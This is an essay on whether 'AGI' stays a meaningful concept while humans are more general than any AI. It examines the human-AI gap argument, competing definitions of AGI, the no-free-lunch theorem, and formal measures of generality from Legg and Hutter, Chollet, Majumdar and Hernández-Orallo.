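# Whether AGI is still a useful concept while humans are more generally intelligent than any AI

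## The argument and the terms it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of tasks as people can. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a few, however well it does them. Researchers have proposed many stricter definitions but agree on none. A common reply is that nobody needs an exact definition yet, because people can still do things that no machine can, and "AGI" refers to closing that gap.

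The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds puzzle-based tests of AI, has put this reply bluntly. In the summer of 2025 it released a preview of a test made of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and even the goal. Its launch page, *ARC-AGI-3*, described the test as evidence of a wide gap between human and artificial intelligence and added, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The foundation meant a gap in how little experience a person or a machine needs to learn something new.

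Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave a companion definition that same week in Scientific American's interview *AI’s Achilles Heel*. He said AGI exists once nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. He offered this as an alternative to the foundation's more technical definition, an artificial system that matches the learning efficiency of a human. The two definitions agree only if the "problems" include learning something unfamiliar in a limited number of tries. A system that had practised every known kind of problem might solve any problem of those kinds that people posed and still learn far more slowly than a child.

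### The gap argument, premise by premise

Written out, the gap argument runs as follows.

1. Humans have a breadth of ability: they can do, and learn to do, a very wide range of tasks.
2. No AI system matches that breadth.
3. A real difference that people can observe gives a target meaning, even when nobody can define the target exactly.
4. So AGI, the closing of that difference, is a meaningful target.

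Some psychologists reject Premise 1, though it looks the easiest to accept. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, said, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. In the same article, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan disputes the "g factor", the single underlying ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

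Neither objection defeats the premise as stated, because the premise requires only a wide range of tasks, whether or not a single faculty underlies them. It would be more damaging to show that ranges of ability can't be sensibly ordered, so that "wider" means nothing when each of two ranges includes tasks the other lacks. It would also be more damaging to show that the human range looks wide only because humans wrote the list of tasks.

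Premise 2 is an empirical claim, so it can be true one year and false the next. A single AI system that did everything the chosen humans can do would make it false. On Kamradt's wording, one task that those humans can do and AI can't is enough to support the premise. Refuting it would mean searching for such a task and finding none, but a search can also find nothing because the searchers ran out of ideas. When ARC Prize published its data on human players in April 2026, it wrote in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that an OpenAI model had overtaken the human baseline for efficiency on the same test, yet it declined to call the model AGI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has pointed to other gaps, listing continual learning, memory and consistent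 reasoning as still missing, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Premise 2 is also ambiguous. An AI system fails Kamradt's test if there is any task that the chosen humans can do and it can't. Saying that humans are *more general* means instead that the set of tasks they can do is, in some sense, larger. A system could do many times as many tasks as humans can and still lack one ability that every adult has, such as remembering last week's conversation. It would fail Kamradt's test, but it would be odd to call it less general than a person. Anyone who relies on the gap argument has to say which of these claims they are making, and most statements of the argument mix the two.

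Philosophically, the argument depends most on premise 3. To defeat it, a critic would have to show that "the gap" is really many gaps, closing at different times, so that a listener can no longer tell which one the speaker means. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, holds roughly this view. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which people could usefully refer to while every existing system was far from it. She thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. If she is right, premise 3 held in 2005 and fails now, even though humans can still do things that machines cannot.

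The gap argument concerns only whether the term "AGI" refers to anything. It does not show that AGI is a good goal, since a target can have a clear meaning and still be a poor thing to aim at. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to AGI as a goal. The gap argument cannot answer that objection, but its conclusion does not depend on doing so.

### Where the term came from

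The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of Google DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing Gubrud had used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote.

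Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates the episode to "2002 or so". He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI", but he thought that title was too controversial. He emailed friends to ask for a better one, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he preferred it to the alternatives.

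The main alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Goertzel objected that the term needlessly disparaged systems like Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, by implying they were weak. He also objected that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and the editors did not want to take a position on that question in a book title.

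The term "AGI" was meant to draw a contrast with the AI of its day. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers in the late 1990s were frustrated by a field that seemed to be training computers for single tasks such as games, and that they used "AGI" to try to get back to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She adds that many of the supposedly frivolous projects later helped the field. The two accounts differ on whether the contrast was fair, but in both, researchers used "AGI" to describe the direction research ought to take without having to define an endpoint.

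The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book does not mention humans. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. The editors certainly had people in mind, since Goertzel describes the book's subject as broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". But they expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He has also warned against reading "general" as "total", because every real system has limits, though some are more general than others. That warning is compatible with the gap argument, which requires only that humans be more general than any AI. But the argument uses humans as the standard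 for generality, and the book's definition does not.

### Breadth and level

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but can do nothing outside arithmetic, so it has a very high level of ability and almost no breadth. The first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had great breadth at a modest level. It would attempt an essay, a recipe, a short computer program or a question about tax law, and did a fair number of these badly. Toner says it was not human level in most ways but was clearly "general" in a sense that earlier AI had not been. Everyday definitions of AGI tend not to separate level from breadth. The CBS News glossary *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* describes AGI as an AI system reaching the same level of learning, reasoning and cognitive performance as a human, and does not mention breadth.

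The best-known attempt to keep them apart comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind that sorts systems into a grid. One side of the grid is generality, with two columns, narrow and general. The other is performance:

- "Emerging" systems equal an unskilled human or do somewhat better.
- "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
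- "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles.
- "Superhuman" systems outdo everyone.

A system's general rating depends on the minimum standard it meets across most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its competitors "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but below that level at most other tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains the scheme using AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

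Breadth and level are separate ideas, but a measurement of breadth always presupposes a level. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target threshold of performance. In symbols, for a list of $n$ tasks and a threshold $\theta$:

$$B(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of tasks on which the system reaches } \theta}{n}$$

On an invented list of 100 tasks, a calculator might reach the threshold on two, wherever it is set. An early chatbot such as ChatGPT might reach an unskilled person's standard on 90 and a skilled person's on 20. "ChatGPT was general" would then be true at the unskilled threshold and false at the skilled one, even if everyone agreed about what ChatGPT could do.

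At least one well-known dispute has this form. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the day already were AGI, because their range of possible uses had become so open. Morris and colleagues answered that a model's generality is not yet good enough if it can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct. Their own grid does not specify which tasks to include or how many a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, as Scientific American pointed out.

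The two-column split is also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as all-or-nothing, and proposed five degrees based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the two schemes side by side. The gap argument fits better with degrees, since its central claim is that humans are *more* general.

Another choice is whether to measure what a system can do today or what it can learn to do. François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Two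 systems with the same present skills could differ enormously on that measure. For example, a list of a person's present skills would omit their ability to learn to drive in thirty lessons.

### Which humans

"Human" can refer to at least three standards, or comparators: a typical adult, an expert in each field (a surgeon for surgery, a translator for translation), or humanity as a whole, which includes everything that any person or group of people can do. Parity is the point at which one AI system matches the breadth of the chosen comparator. Separate programs for chess, translation and protein structure prediction can't be counted together towards parity, because each is still a narrow system.

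The expert standard is more demanding than it sounds, because no person meets it. A professional surgeon is usually a beginner at translation, tax law and the violin. A machine that matched only the median professional in every field would have a wider range than any human who has ever lived. On a fixed list of tasks, a machine would match a typical adult no later than it matched experts, and it would match experts no later than it matched all of humanity. This order doesn't determine whether the intervals last months or decades.

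Current definitions of AGI differ in what they compare AI with and in which qualities they compare. OpenAI's definition is in its 2018 charter. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the definition that grew out of Chollet's work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws its definition from the psychology of intelligence testing.

| Source | Definition of AGI | What it compares with humans | Comparator |
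|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Results at work that has economic value | Unstated; presumably the people who do the work |
| Google DeepMind (Morris and colleagues) | At least as capable as a human at most tasks; the "Competent" grade fits most earlier definitions | Performance, task by task | Adults who have the skill in question |
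| Chollet (*ARC-AGI-3*) | Able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Efficiency of learning | Any human |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Scores in ten areas of mental ability | One well-educated adult |

Of the four definitions, only OpenAI's requires autonomy, and it requires the machine to outperform people, while Google DeepMind's requires it to equal them. OpenAI's also ties AGI to economic value. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, and that law or social resistance could keep a system from doing work it is capable of. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work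 nor autonomy.

Google DeepMind has changed which people it compares AI systems with. Its 2023 scheme counts only people who have the relevant skill, so when the task is writing English, only literate, fluent adults count. The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues gives the same tests to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It then places the system within that sample on each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. A system could do well against this sample but poorly against the 2023 comparison group, since most people in a representative sample have no special training in most tasks.

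Hendrycks and colleagues are the most explicit of the four. Their standard is what well-educated individuals frequently can do, excluding the combined knowledge of all such individuals. They aim to define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of families of AGI definitions, rates this approach highly for naming its reference class precisely, with the reservation that the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for a person's prompt or must act unasked.

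Kamradt's companion definition is much looser on this point. He told Scientific American that "the average human" can do the foundation's puzzles. In the same interview, he said that the average person scored 66 percent on the second version of the test, and that the pooled answers of five to ten people contained every correct solution. So "humans can do it" meant that a small group could solve all the puzzles between them. If an AI system had scored 80 percent, it would have beaten the average person, but there would still have been problems that humans could do and AI could not.

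### Direction, threshold and measure

People use a concept like AGI for at least three purposes. The first is to give researchers and the public a rough idea of the direction in which AI is heading or ought to head. The second is to mark a threshold, an event with a date, after which a contract changes or a new danger begins. The third is to measure how far a given system has come. Morris and colleagues describe the first two when they write that AGI is a north-star goal for many in the field, and that some people use it to identify the point at which extreme risks appear.

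The gap argument supports using AGI to indicate a direction, and it only requires the gap between humans and AI to be large compared with any disagreement about where AGI begins. Two researchers who would never agree on that threshold can still agree that a system that learns unfamiliar tasks is closer to AGI than a spam filter is. The argument works less well when the gap is small or uneven. If one new system has a better memory and another reasons better, "towards human breadth" is too vague to determine which is ahead.

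A threshold needs a comparator, a list of tasks and a required level, and the gap argument supplies none of these. It can show that nobody has crossed the threshold, as long as the gap is plain on everyone's definition, and in that sense ARC Prize's 2025 sentence was safe. But it cannot identify the day on which somebody does cross it. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave up on the idea of such a day, saying that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Executives have still announced its arrival, most recently in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that these statements specified no definition or test.

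Measurement is the most demanding use of the concept, because it requires saying how far a system is from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues score systems from 0 to 100 percent, with each of ten areas worth a tenth. Equal weighting is a choice to favor breadth, and it means that a system unable to store any new long-term memories could still score 90 percent. Burnell and colleagues instead report a profile across the faculties they define, which avoids that problem but leaves readers to decide how a strength in one faculty offsets a weakness in another.

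The ARC Prize Foundation instead tries to measure the "residual gap" directly. *ARC-AGI-3* calls that gap "definitionally a moving target", so the test needs a new version as AI improves. Each version can rank the AI systems of its time against people. But scores drop towards zero when a new version replaces puzzles that AI systems have mastered with ones they fail, even though no system has become worse. A low score on the new version therefore shows that some gap remains, but gives little indication of how much of the earlier gap has closed.

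## Formal theory: whether humans are general and whether breadth can be ranked

The gap argument begins with the premise that people can do, and learn to do, a very wide range of tasks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks people overestimate how general they are. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said on a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

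LeCun's favourite evidence is chess. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that by AGI people mean human-level AI, and that the term rests on a hidden assumption that human ability is general. He argues that evolution gave humans whatever helped the species survive, and that if this had included general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess. People also once made careers of filling in logarithm tables, and science fiction writers once tested a robot's intelligence by having it solve integrals, which computers now do easily. On the podcast he said that humans lose at chess because playing well means searching a tree of possible moves, and human memory is too small to search it broadly.

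### The case that humans are specialists

LeCun co-wrote the fullest statement of this view. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defend four claims about the present concept before proposing a replacement for it:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An AI system can be extremely useful without being general.
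3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.

The gap argument is compatible with the second and third claims, because it isn't about which systems are useful and its defenders start by admitting that nobody agrees on a definition. The first claim seems to contradict the argument's opening premise.

Goldfeder and colleagues think people conflate two ideas when they call humans general: that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk, handle small objects and reason abstractly, and that human intelligence can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They call both ideas circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it. Against the first, they point out that an educated adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven.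 Against the second, they argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is superb compared with other people but weak compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. They also cite echolocation, which some animals do well and humans don't. They conclude that humans adapt very well within the range of tasks that mattered in evolution and poorly outside it, and that people don't notice because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

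The fourth claim depends heavily on the first. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and open to assessment, and they list seven definitions that fail. Four fail for inconsistency, in each case because the definition uses "general" for something limited, such as the abilities of a well-educated adult. Anyone who reads "general" as "wide" rather than "unlimited" will see no inconsistency in them.

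Another argument for the same conclusion defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that suits one league's rules may fail under another's. There would then be as many intelligences as there are pairs of goals and environments, and no reason to expect one ability behind them all. Like the psychologist Alison Gopnik's objection, this counts against an all-purpose faculty, but the gap argument doesn't depend on one.

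### No free lunch

Critics of general intelligence often appeal to a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Imagine an algorithm searching for high values of an unknown function $f$, which assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many points. The algorithm checks one point at a time, never repeats a point, and may use what it has seen to choose the next. Write $d_m^y$ for the sequence of values it has found after $m$ checks. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

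$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function. In words, if every function counts equally, no search method does better than any other.

A small example helps explain this. Three boxes may each hold a coin or be empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone opens the boxes one at a time until they find a coin. They find one in the first box in four arrangements, in the second box they open in two, and in the third in one. In the last arrangement there is no coin. These counts are the same whatever order the person uses. A rule such as "if the left box is empty, try the right one" doesn't change them either, because across all eight arrangements an empty left box gives no information about the right one.

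The same reasoning covers learning from examples. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states informally that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions. A learner that does well on some problems must do badly on others, and it does well only because its built-in assumptions happen to fit. Strictly, the result concerns errors on cases the learner hasn't already seen.

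The theorem is sound, but its uniform average assumes a world without structure. One hundred yes-or-no cases have $2^{100}$ possible patterns of answers, but there are fewer than $2^{51}$ descriptions of 50 bits or less, so fewer than one pattern in 500 trillion can be compressed to half its length. Nearly all the patterns in the average look like coin flips, in which knowing 99 answers doesn't help predict the hundredth. The problems people meet have regularities, such as that unsupported objects fall and that people with a fever usually have other symptoms. A learner that expects regularities can therefore beat one that doesn't on every problem either will ever face, without contradicting the theorem.

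In 2001 Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that the result holds for a set of functions if and only if shuffling any function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. The set of smooth curves fails this condition, since shuffling a smooth curve's values usually produces a jagged one.

The theorem proves less about humans than the people who cite it want it to. Under the uniform average, a person, a chess program and a random guesser all tie. If that shows that humans are not general, it also shows that nothing could be, and it gives no reason to think that humans are more specialised than anything else.

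Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions that require ability at every computable task, and it gives some reason to doubt those definitions. They add a separate argument about resources: a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This assumes that each task needs its own resources, but one investment can serve many tasks. Learning to read takes a child a few years and then helps with history, cooking and tax returns. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and they cite evidence that it hurts when tasks compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger is an empirical question about the particular tasks and system.

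### Universal intelligence

If equal weights make every agent tie, one remedy is to use unequal ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The parts are these:

- $E$ is the set of all computable environments that give out rewards, scaled so that the total reward in any environment lies between 0 and 1. A game of noughts and crosses is an environment, and so is a stock market, if a computer could simulate it.
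- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on some fixed reference computer. Simple environments have short programs.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20.

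An agent scores well by getting rewards in many environments, especially simple ones, which get more weight. This weighting reflects a preference for simple explanations, and because of it the agents no longer tie. Each agent gets a single number, so any two can be compared, and in principle we could use the formula to determine whether a human is more general than a given machine.

In practice it doesn't settle this. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every environment, so nobody can work out the score exactly. The weights also depend on the reference computer, since an environment with a short program on one machine can have a long program on another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any computable agent, some choice of reference computer puts the agent arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. A realistic hospital would also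 take an enormous program to simulate, so it would have almost no weight compared with noughts and crosses, and a surgeon's score would hardly reflect their skill at surgery.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system can perform well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, so an agent that fails in most environments still gets a score. The objection would be a good one if the definition set a threshold. The formula shows that "more general than" can have an exact meaning once somebody has fixed how much weight each environment gets. Choosing the weights is the hard part, because mathematics doesn't determine which ones are right.

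### Generality relative to a list of tasks

Majumdar builds a whole theory around this dependence. He argues that "A is AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "Paris is north of". The full form is

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

where $A$ is the agent, $\mathcal{T}$ a family of tasks, $\mu$ a distribution that says how often each task comes up (not, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment), $\Pi$ a way of scoring performance, and $B$ a budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources. An agent counts as AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. The first is breadth:

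$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The agent must reach the pass mark $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ on a task drawn at random from $\mu$. The other axioms cover adapting within a task, transferring what it learned to new tasks, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing goals, using tools, knowing how confident to be, and respecting constraints.

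Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, puts all the weight on the first and then all the weight on the second, and sets the pass marks between the agent's two scores. The proof is valid, but a single task is not a reasonable test of general ability. It doesn't show that two sensible distributions, each covering thousands of varied tasks, would give different verdicts.

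In another theorem, Majumdar proves that an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution of tasks equals its score on its worst task, because that distribution puts all its weight there. An agent that completely fails one task therefore scores zero. Every human would also score zero, which makes this standard useless for comparing people with machines.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy the AGI property, but his theorem is weaker because it requires a shift larger than $\delta$, the failure rate that the breadth axiom tolerates. Suppose the axiom allows 5 percent failures and an agent fails 2 percent. Moving weight onto a task that the agent fails will break the axiom only after a little more than 3 percent of the total has moved. If the agent already fails exactly 5 percent, an arbitrarily small shift of this kind can break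 the axiom, as Majumdar claims.

His last main result is that no program can correctly decide, from an agent's code, whether any given agent is AGI. He derives this from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs do. But Rice's theorem covers programs with no limit on their running time, and Majumdar's agents all work within a budget. A tester with a finite list of tasks and a time limit can run the agent. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it also applies to "this program plays legal chess", which is still a meaningful property.

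Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify a task distribution, and that dates for its arrival are category errors. The first claim seems right about any exact threshold. It weakens the gap argument less than it might seem to, because he allows a speaker to specify a class of acceptable distributions instead of one. If humans outperform a machine under every distribution in a broad, sensible class, we can say that humans are more general without choosing among them. How often that happens depends on the size of the human lead.

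### Hassabis's reply

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis answered LeCun on the social network X. LeCun was "just plain incorrect", he wrote, and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", a distinction that Elon Musk endorsed. As quoted in The Decoder, Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning. His claim was about what such a system can do in theory. A general architecture, "in the Turing Machine sense", can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he considers both human brains and AI foundation models to be approximate Turing machines. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can.)

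Goldfeder and colleagues respond that it isn't obvious that brains approximate Turing machines. Even if brains do, they argue, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That response is fair, but Hassabis's Turing machine point also counts too many things as general. Given unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program, but no one thinks it had general intelligence. Being able to run a program is also different from being able to learn it from experience. A bigger problem for the gap argument is that Hassabis counts both brains and today's AI models as approximate Turing machines. If that is what generality means, there is no gap in generality between them.

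He uses a more demanding standard when he talks about what AI still lacks. Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports him saying at a summit in New Delhi that his measure of AGI is a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He added that a truly general system should not win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make mistakes in elementary mathematics. Current AI falls short of that standard, but the standard is again human ability rather than anything computable.

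Hassabis's point about chess is stronger. He is impressed that people could invent the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of what people can do with the memory and time they actually have. Nothing in the ancestral environment rewarded solving differential equations or landing aircraft, yet millions of people have learned to do such things. Goldfeder and colleagues can reply that these skills draw on older ones, such as planning and spatial reasoning. But if a few evolved abilities are enough for calculus and air traffic control, then the range of tasks that humans "evolved to address" is very wide.

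Goldfeder and colleagues come close to conceding this. They write that humans may be specialised but are "capable of accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", and Premise 1 of the gap argument requires no more than that. LeCun likewise told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion of his views, reasonably concludes that his complaint is about terminology and that he could just say "human-level AI". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that terminology matters a great deal when it defines a field's goal, because researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them. Their reply addresses whether AGI is a good goal, not whether the gap is real.

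### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* offers a middle way between human skill and ability at everything. He agrees that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and he limits his measure to a chosen scope of tasks. In a slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over that scope is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

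For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system must reach, and $\omega_T$ is a weight that makes skill on different tasks comparable. $C$ is a curriculum, a particular course of experience that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability. In the fraction, $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, which measures how much of the final solution goes beyond what the training examples already contain. $P_T$ measures how much relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ measures how much relevant information it took in during the curriculum.

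Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both began with built-in knowledge worth 0.1. The first needed experience worth 0.4 and the second needed 0.9. Their fractions are $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and $0.5/1.0 = 0.5$, so the first learned twice as efficiently.

Chollet's measure partly answers LeCun's chess example. A chess program beats Carlsen, but its search method came from its programmers, or its skill came from an enormous number of practice games, so it would score much lower on Chollet's measure than its playing strength suggests. Somebody still has to choose the scope and the weights $\omega_T$, though. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defines his terms using the length of the shortest possible program, so nobody can compute them exactly. He chose a human scope on purpose, and Goldfeder and colleagues, whose own proposal resembles his, mainly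 object to his calling the result general.

### Whether "more general than" is an ordering

The no-free-lunch theorem and the arguments of LeCun and Majumdar are good reasons to doubt unlimited generality, but the argument from the gap between human and AI generality doesn't require it. A city can offer a wider range of food than a village without offering every dish, and humans can be more general than an AI system despite being very bad at echolocation and mediocre at chess.

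The argument may need a way to say which of two ranges of ability is wider. This is easy when one range contains the other. If a person does at least as well as a machine on every task and better on some, the person dominates the machine, and any sensible measure will rank the person higher. But machines have beaten people at arithmetic for decades, so humans no longer dominate them. When each is better at some tasks, the ranking depends on how the measure combines results across tasks.

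Ranking breadth can go badly wrong. In a hypothetical case with five families of tasks, a human scores 0.7 on each, while a model scores 1.0 on the first three and 0.2 on the last two.

| Rule for comparing breadth | Human | Model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.70 | 0.68 | Human |
| Mean with the first three families counted double | 0.70 | 0.80 | Model |
| Families passed at 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Human |
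| Families passed at 0.8 | 0 | 3 | Model |
| Families in which it beats the other | 2 | 3 | Model |
| Highest score reached in at least four families | 0.7 | 0.2 | Human |

Each of these rules is defensible. The plain mean is Majumdar's "generality functional" with all five families equally likely. The last row is his alternative for people who care about reliability, and it allows failures in one of the five families. If it allowed failures in two, the model would have the higher score in that row, 1.0 to 0.7.

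People who disagree about whether AI is already general may be applying different rules from the table. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, the Google researcher says he can't see how anyone can deny that current models have general intelligence when, though "certainly jagged", they are better than he and his interviewer are at a lot of things. That is roughly the rule that counts wins, which puts the model in the example ahead. Hassabis's complaint about systems that win mathematics medals and then make elementary mistakes is closer to the rule in the last row, so the two men could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about whether the humans or the model are more general.

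The human's lead on the plain mean is also very thin. The model's three strong families have 60 percent of the total weight, and the model overtakes the human once they have more than 62.5 percent. Dividing the list differently can reverse the ranking too, even though nobody's abilities have changed. If somebody splits a strong family such as "writing" into "letters" and "reports", and the model scores 1.0 on both, its mean rises to 0.73 and it overtakes the human. Splitting a weak family instead lowers the model's mean to 0.60.

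A calculator that scores 1.0 on one family and nothing on the other four gives a very different result. That family has 20 percent of the weight in a plain mean and would need more than 70 percent for the calculator to overtake the human. No reasonable person would weight arithmetic that heavily, so people can agree that humans are more general than calculators without agreeing on the weights. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that treats humans as clear examples of general intelligence and calculators as clear examples of its absence without setting exact boundaries, presumably for this reason. The sensible weightings are, in practice, Majumdar's class of acceptable distributions. While the gap is large, they all give the same answer. As the gap narrows and AI becomes much better at some tasks than at others, they start to conflict, and the claim that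 humans are more general partly reflects the speaker's choice of weights.

Greg Kamradt's test avoids the problem of weights because AI fails it if there is even one task that people can do and AI can't. In the example, the human scores 0.7 and the AI 0.2 on two families, whatever the weights. The test needs a list of tasks and a pass mark, but it doesn't require ranking whole ranges of tasks.

### A measure of breadth apart from level

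Most of the rules in the table also mix breadth with level. An average lets a very high score in one family make up for a very low score in another. José Hernández-Orallo, Bao Sheng Loe and colleagues tried to separate the two in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They reason that no agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, so generality should mean succeeding at all kinds of task *up to some level of difficulty*.

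To apply it, testers give every task a difficulty $h$ and record the share of tasks at each difficulty that the agent gets right, $\psi(h)$. Plotted against difficulty, this gives a curve that usually starts high and falls. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls:

$$\text{capability} = \int \psi(h)\,dh \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \left(\int \psi(h)\,dh\right)^2}}$$

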